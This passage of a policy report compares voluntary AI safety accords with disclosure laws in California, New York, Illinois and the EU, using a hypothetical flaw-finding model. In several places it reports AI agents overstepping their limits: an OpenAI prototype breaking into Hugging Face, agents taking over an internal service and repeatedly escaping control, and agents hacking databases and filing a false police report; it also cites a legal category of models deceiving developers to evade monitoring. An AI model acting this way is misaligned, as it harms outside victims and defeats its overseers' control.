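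Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it.

The table compares the accord with the two earlier agreements on the points that matter most for disclosure.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the public | For significant new releases | On how the company meets its commitments, with exceptions | None |
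| Information for governments | "Work toward" sharing | Details withheld from the public, "as appropriate" | None |
| Contact between companies | A forum, which can share information on risks | "Work toward" sharing | Regular meetings on standards |
| Outside checks | Experts help with red-teaming | External red-teaming | An auditor assesses the controls |
| Models still in training | Protection of weights | Risk assessment, "as appropriate" | Monitoring by internal controls |

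The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on what happens inside a company. It covers models during training, so a company can't ignore a dangerous model just because it has no plans to release it. It also provides a way for bad news to reach the board. This could have helped at OpenAI, which ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to a *New York Times* report that Duball cites.

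The accord includes no promise to disclose anything to the public, the government or other companies. Every report it describes goes no further than the board committee. The auditor is the only outsider certain to learn anything, and none of the four points requires the auditor to publish findings or take them to officials. The auditor also checks only whether controls operate as the company intended, not whether they are strong enough.

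Two weeks later, the government asked for more. The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's task force overseeing the accord, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its leaders, Emil Michael of the defence department, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so its warning about delays rests on the government's general influence over the companies.

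### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable agreed with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

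The timetable adds a roadmap, the only element that might reach the public, because a company that "announces" one presumably shows it to someone outside. But the roadmap will describe controls the company plans to build, and need not include test results or incidents. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

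LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, at least if it does so publicly, but it will be much harder for them to check whether it has adopted minimum standards that only its own staff can read.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

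Two international agreements followed the accord within ten weeks. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike under the accord, signatory companies promise to share information externally, through alerts about serious incidents. They also promise outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign.

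The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 came out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organiser, drafted the ten principles, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the signers. The signers promise to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are also too general for an outsider to tell what would breach them.

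### What defenders and critics say about such pacts

Defenders of the accord see it as a start, as Zuckerberg said after the signing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that innovation and safety do not conflict because companies develop technology for both. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

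The practical argument for a pact is that Congress has not passed a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. If that is right, a two-page agreement that companies can revise in a few weeks may suit the technology better than a statute. Companies have also acted without a legal order. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

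Trump mainly argued that the companies would be "policing each other", because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. The Grok 4 dispute gives this some support, since researchers at two rivals criticised xAI in public and the card appeared six weeks later. But those researchers could complain only because everyone could see that the card was missing. Under the accord, weak controls and worrying audits stay within the company, so competitors can't see them.

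Critics doubt that companies will act against their own interests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The accord can't be the reason for everything the companies agreed to do, because they were already doing some of it or had promised it before, as Rugaber and colleagues note.

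The critics have the better case on disclosure, because the accord contains so little of it. The defenders' case is stronger on internal controls, because any company that lacked an independent board committee or outside auditor will have to make a real change. The two positions are partly compatible. When the Seoul commitments came out, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them as an important step and said regulation would have to accompany them.

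### When a broken promise counts as deception

American consumer law can sometimes penalise a company for breaking a voluntary commitment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

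The agency has often used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy. It alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The settlement, which became final in 2012, ordered the company to stop but included no fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This case suggests that a first broken promise usually leads to an order, and that a large penalty follows only if the company violates the order.

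How easily a regulator can hold an AI company to a safety promise depends on the wording. A company that tells customers it tests every model for a certain danger before release, but doesn't, has made a false statement of fact. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had misled anyone by saying it "aims" to share information "as appropriate". A company can also protect itself by revising its safety framework before it releases a model, as long as it announces the change.

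Another obstacle is materiality, meaning whether a promise is likely to affect customers' choices. A business customer might well choose a supplier because of its promises about testing or security, but few customers choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to brief the government about unreleased models. Breaking that kind of promise would therefore be hard to punish as deception, even if the promise were explicit.

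No regulator or court appears to have punished a frontier developer for breaking a voluntary promise to share safety information. The closest cases involve smaller companies and claims about how well a product works. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle FTC charges that it had never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer. In 2024 Pieces Technologies settled with the Texas attorney general, who alleged that it had misled hospitals about how often its AI made things up. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, but according to Duball that suit alleges a violation of California's computer access and fraud law.

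The December deadlines could make a deception case easier to bring. If a company falsely announced in January that it had hired an independent auditor, that would be the kind of factual claim that deception law covers. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he will know what the companies have promised. But he might not sue a company that his own task force is trying to keep in a voluntary agreement.

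### The flaw-finding model under the later promises

Suppose the company in the test case has signed both the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, and that all the accord's deadlines have passed by the January when it discovers what its model can do. Its internal controls should detect the ability, because they have to cover cybersecurity. The safety team would then know, and the board committee should receive a report. This is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, under which the directors might have heard nothing until the launch.

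The outside auditor may also learn of the ability, but its job is to judge whether the controls work. If the controls detected the ability and the company restricted access to the model, the auditor could report that they had worked, even though the makers of the flawed software would still know nothing.

Under the Seoul text, the company should share with its home government, "as appropriate", the details that it withholds from the public. The company could cite this as a reason to tell officials in January, but the wording would also let it wait until June, and no outsider would know that it had chosen to wait. The Paris Call would add nothing, because its alerts are for serious incidents and the model has not caused one.

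If the company's own framework instead promised to notify the government within 30 days of finding such an ability, that promise would be specific. Officials would know by the end of February whether the company had kept it, but only if they had another way of learning about the model, which they probably wouldn't if the company stayed silent. Its customers, who had bought an older model for other reasons, would have little basis for a complaint of deception.

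## Laws that require disclosure

A company that breaks a promise to brief officials is hard to punish, because someone has to show that the company misled customers. Under a disclosure law, failing to report is itself a violation. The United States had such a duty for 15 months, under an order President Biden signed in 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since put similar duties into statutes.

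### The federal reporting rule of 2023

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing very large AI models or intended to. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refused risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

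The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations that a computer carries out during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report:

- any training they were carrying out or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure;
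- the results of red-teaming, including tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself;
- the location and power of any very large computing cluster.

The duty began when a company planned to train a model, so officials could learn of the model long before its release. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, lets developers choose whether to give this early notice.

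The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using the power. That September the department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports, and it expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department published none of the companies' answers, so outsiders can't judge whether officials learned anything useful from them.

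A duty that rests on an executive order lasts only as long as the president wants it to. Trump ended this one without a vote in Congress or any finding that the reports were useless. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later president could restore the duty just as quickly. But a company that expects the next president to repeal a rule has little reason to build a reporting system around it, and an agency has little time to learn how to use the reports.

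### What California's SB 53 requires

California passed its disclosure law on the second attempt. The legislature approved a stricter bill in 2024 that required safety tests, annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An expert group then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed principles for legislation without backing any particular bill. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

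SB 53 uses the same threshold as the 2023 order, 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model above that threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If a criminal uses a model as a tool to hack a bank, the crime probably falls outside the definition, however large the loss.

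A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company still chooses the thresholds, and it can legally loosen its own rules. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

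Developers also have to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The earlier voluntary commitments included no such deadline. Grok 4's model card appeared 42 days after release, a delay that would now break the law if the model and its maker met the thresholds.

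The most important duty for unreleased models is that a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The word "any" leaves a gap, since a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. But a company's framework must explain how it assesses these risks, so skipping an assessment described there would break the law's framework requirement instead.

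Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
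3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A test designed to provoke such behaviour doesn't count.

Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's model weights, the company would have no incident to report until someone was hurt. Kolt and colleagues proposed including near misses, but only the fourth kind of incident covers them.

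A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what sort of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. Readers of a redacted document therefore know that something is missing, which they would not have known under the White House commitments. California's public-records law doesn't apply to incident reports or to the summaries on internal use, and the office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

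Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in that group, this is 0.2% of annual revenue. A single maximum penalty would not have changed the company's decision in the earlier illustration, where a warning about the flaw-finding model left it $8 million worse off. The fine alone is a weak incentive, though the law may still influence companies through publicity or the trouble of a lawsuit.

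### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's legislature at first went further than California's. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that it passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

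New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also puts a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois, unlike the other two states, will require independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that leading developers there will have to submit their frameworks to annual audits of whether they comply with their own standards. New York's bill once had a similar requirement but lost it during months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced.

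The table shows where the three laws agree and differ. It draws on comparisons by the accounting firm KPMG (2026) and the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and Crowell & Moring (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
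| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Computation threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Explicit exemption for university research | No | Yes | No |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

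The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, reviewed all three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It concluded that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to give more information to a regulator and less to the public. Its strictest duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. The duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

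A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The company must also assess and reduce the risks, keep technical documents ready for the Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into particular documents and deadlines.

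| What the AI Office receives under the act and code | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of the company knowing that it does or will |
| The company's full safety framework | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
| A report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards | By release, with a short extension in some cases |
| First report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Within two days of learning that the model was involved |
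| First report of a serious security breach, including stolen weights | Within five days |
| First report of a death | Within ten days |

A theft of model weights is reportable in Europe even if nobody has been hurt. The two American laws already drafted in detail on this point require injury for a theft to count as an incident, so some thefts would be reportable in Europe but not in California.

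Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, but Meta still has to obey the act itself.

The AI Office receives the framework and the model report in full, unless national security law forbids it. The act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Under the code, companies publish summaries only as far as needed to deal with systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. A European reader may therefore learn more about a model from the report that California requires its developer to publish.

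Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The Commission doesn't appear to have imposed such a fine yet, so it's unclear how readily it will use this power.

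The act is also weak on internal models. Its duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. If a company uses a model only for its own work, the AI Office may have no right to a report on it. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

### What the laws have produced

The main effect of the American laws so far has been to make large developers publish frameworks. Crowell & Moring describes one that a company wrote specifically to meet the requirements of all three states. The number of incidents companies have reported in California is still unknown. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

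The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused the company of launching the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

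Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word. The framework is now binding, so the attorney general can sue over the same facts. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and vague wording gives a company more ways to defend itself. No public enforcement action appears to have followed the dispute.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a larger gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. It caused no injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. Lawyers might have argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but they would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

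Many other incidents would raise the same difficulty. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four campaign groups filed against five AI companies, lists several, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Officials would surely want to know that AI agents had done these things, but none of the incidents obviously meets SB 53's definition.

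In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which the company had once opposed. The extension would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover the events of 5 July, when agents took over a service inside OpenAI, because the victim was the developer itself.

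California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws as its basis. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 prohibits that if the policies are part of the published framework.

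According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, even when subpoenaed. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the allegation that OpenAI sent little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims yet.

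If they are true, California used a subpoena to get a number that no voluntary disclosure had included, but it learned few of the facts behind that number. A subpoena also helps only officials who already suspect something. If companies had been regularly required to report each loss of control, the state would have learned of the incidents one by one, possibly including those in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

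In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and more openness about AI that develops its own successors. They also go beyond disclosure, calling for standards set by the state and a power to order a shutdown. Most of these measures need new legislation.

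### Choices left to regulators

Much of what disclosure laws achieve depends on how officials apply them. The Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, *Trust but Verify* by Ziosi and colleagues, identifies three early decisions that will shape the results for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

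The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a good reason to demand detailed frameworks, since a precise one would have made clear what OpenAI had to do. But a company that can be sued for every deviation may promise less, or fill its framework with procedures that are easy to follow and do little for safety. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking for precise thresholds and tests while letting the company choose its methods.

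A wider definition of an incident would make the reports harder to sort. If one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a dozen developers might together file hundreds of reports a year. The office could ask for a few lines on each minor event and a full account only when an event showed a new kind of behaviour or affected outsiders. It would also need staff who could recognise when several small events had the same cause.

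In their guide, Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and say that California still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Their group had ties to several sides of the debate. By the time the guide appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser had moved to OpenAI.

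### Costs, outdated thresholds and leaks

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on a list of the ten worst kinds of AI legislation, which it says would bury the technology in "mountains of paperwork". The laws apply to few companies, and reporting costs a tiny fraction of what they spend on training a frontier model. The institute's concern about cost would be serious if the laws applied to every AI start-up.

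The objection that disclosure laws keep new companies out of the market is stronger against computation thresholds than against revenue thresholds. A small company that trains a frontier model in California has to report incidents and publish basic facts, but it doesn't have to provide the framework or the risk summaries until its revenue passes $500 million. This exemption protects new competitors but somewhat reduces safety, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any customers could build a very dangerous model and have to tell the state little about it.

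Thresholds based on computation also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later. A model with that ability would then be well below the American threshold but still just above the European one.

Legislators in California and the EU anticipated that their laws would need updating. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's computation threshold itself, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of the model's abilities. The European approach adapts faster, but companies can more easily predict whether the Californian law will apply to them.

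Developers have good reason to worry that information they give the authorities could leak. In January 2024 an intruder broke into an online system run by CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, in which American chemical plants had to file their security plans and lists of dangerous chemicals. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but warned the plants that it was possible.

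California asks only for summaries, which limits the damage a similar break-in could do. The AI Office asks for full reports, so a break-in there could expose more. The risk of leaks justifies limiting what companies file and how long officials keep it, but it doesn't justify keeping officials unaware of a dangerous capability.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people speak, as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly lenient when the government requires a business to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They are stricter when the government makes a business express opinions.

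xAI used this argument against a different California law, AB 2013, under which developers of generative AI have to publish a summary of their training data. Its suit also called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The state answered that AB 2013 demands only factual, commercial information and no trade secrets, as MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

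The Institute for Law & AI explains that the trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which prevents the government from taking private property without compensation. The claim would be weaker against SB 53, because that law lets companies redact their trade secrets.

The claim about compelled speech might be stronger, since an assessment of catastrophic risk is partly an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California found that the state probably could not make online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports would go to officials and not the public. But that law required companies to judge lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and lets companies describe their own methods.

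A court that accepted the objection could strike down the required risk assessments but leave much of the law in force, because the date of an incident, the number of flaws a model found and the name of an outside evaluator are all facts.

### Conflicting state laws and federal attempts to override them

Companies that operate nationally may have to comply with many different state laws. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), economist Patrick McLaughlin compares this to the tolls that shippers on the medieval Rhine paid to one small state after another. For frontier models, the states have so far avoided most of the problem by copying each other. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne 2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated on purpose, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that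 extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Different deadlines cause little trouble because a company that reports every incident within 72 hours satisfies both New York and California. SB 53 also lets officials accept a federal incident report instead of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict. The states' laws would seriously conflict if one required companies to publish something that another required them to keep secret, but none of the three does so.

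The constitutional version of the objection concerns interstate commerce. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market, and that bills like those in California and New York risk imposing costs outside the state that far outweigh the local benefits. However, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, though most of the cost fell on other states. Those rules could require farmers to rebuild their farms, which is a heavier burden than publishing a report.

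Congress could override state AI laws, but *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that it has twice refused to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried unsuccessfully to add an override to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed that attempt (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

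President Trump responded that December with an executive order against state laws he considered burdensome, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a single national standard. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is now targeting California's AI laws, among others. But neither an executive order nor a task force can overturn a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling, so SB 53 has survived under a hostile administration, which Biden's reporting rule could not do.

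Whether an override would reduce disclosure depends on what replaced the state laws. In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators working inside the companies. Those evaluators could see a model during training, long before SB 53 requires any public report. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress also provided for outside evaluators, but it would have overridden some state laws. After Politico published the draft in October, Anthropic promised to rewrite the override provision. If an override took effect before the federal duties did, neither the overridden state requirements nor the federal ones would apply in the meantime.

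### What the flaw-finding model's maker would have to report

Suppose the company in the test case trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations, has revenue above $500 million and plans to sell the model in Europe and the United States. As before, it finds the ability in January and releases the model in June. The table assumes that every law is fully in force.

| Law | What officials learn before June | What the public learns in June |
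|---|---|---|
| Federal order of 2023 | Training plans, then test results on finding and exploiting flaws | Nothing |
| California | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of the risk assessments and results |
| New York | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois | Whatever reaches the state through its own reporting rules, with an auditor checking the framework once a year | The company's framework, and whatever else the law makes it publish |
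| European Union | That the model exists and exceeds the threshold | A summary, if one is necessary |

The order that Trump revoked would have been the most useful to officials. It named AI models' ability to find software flaws as something to test, and the quarterly reporting rule proposed under it would probably have given officials the results by spring.

In California, the company's first summary would normally be due by April. The company would need to mention the ability only if it thought the model could carry out a catastrophic attack without human oversight. If the model only helped human hackers, the summary could leave the ability out. The company could also have chosen a six-month schedule, if that was reasonable, and reported after the release.

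Even a full summary would go to an emergency agency that must restrict it to staff who need it. SB 53 expressly allows the agency to pass incident reports to the federal government, but this case involves no incident. The law also gives the makers of the flawed software no right to a warning, so until June they would still depend on the company to warn them voluntarily.

The AI Office would have known about the model since before January and could ask the company for documents about it. But the notice of a large training run contains nothing about software flaws, so the office would need a reason to ask. The full risk report would arrive around the day of release.

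## Whether required disclosures are complete and true

Europe's AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete risk report, but it first has to find out that something is missing. Before a company releases a model, it usually holds all the evidence. Officials in California and New York face the same difficulty.

The effect of a legal duty therefore depends on the size of the fine and on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught. Suppose a law requires the maker of the flaw-finding model to report the ability, and reporting costs the company $8 million, as assumed earlier. California's maximum fine is smaller than that, so the company would save money by hiding the ability even if it were certain to be caught. With a European fine of €1.5 billion, hiding the ability costs more on average than reporting it once the chance of discovery passes about half a percent. Regulators seldom impose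 the maximum, though, so the chance would usually have to be higher.

Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the American chemical industry's trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members had to promise to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness with their neighbours. For years no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that failed to follow them.

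King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much toxic waste a plant of a given size and type would normally release, scored each plant against that estimate, and compared members of the programme with non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members.

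Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. After allowing for the kind of company that joined, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The association later tightened the programme and required outside certification. King reports in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that members have since become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

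Researchers could measure this only because a federal law required plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to the programme. But these reports are the companies' own estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared them with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that plants had reported.

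The 2023 White House commitments resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program before certification, while the 2026 accord, with its outside auditors, resembles the later version. The industry's experience suggests that the auditors could make a real difference. But a false report about a model would be harder to catch than one about pollution, because monitors outside a factory can detect its pollution, while outsiders can't measure anything from a model in internal use.

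### Clinical trials and a deadline nobody enforced

A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the rules by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (64%), including 1,722 (41%) on time. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 more than the law allowed, and compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018.

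The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration had not imposed any. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. DeVito and colleagues think the lack of enforcement probably explains the poor record. InSight+, an Australian medical magazine, notes that the same team had found a similar failure on the European register, which is also backed by law.

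AI companies would probably meet deadlines more often than clinical trial sponsors do. In the study, the odds that a drug company reported on time were about three times those of a university or hospital, and sponsors that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. The large AI developers are few and have plenty of money and lawyers, so they are more likely to file a report with too little detail than to file none.

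Sponsors also have to enter a trial in the register near its start, so anyone can later see whether results are missing and compare the reported results with what the sponsor originally said it would measure. AI laws mostly lack this feature. Europe's AI Office gets a partial equivalent when companies notify it of large training runs. SB 53 creates no such list, so nobody can compare the summaries companies file in California with the models they have trained.

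### Restaurant grades and the value of an inspector

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene. Inspectors had scored kitchens out of 100 before then, but few customers saw the scores. Some cities in the county made every restaurant display its grade card, and others let owners choose.

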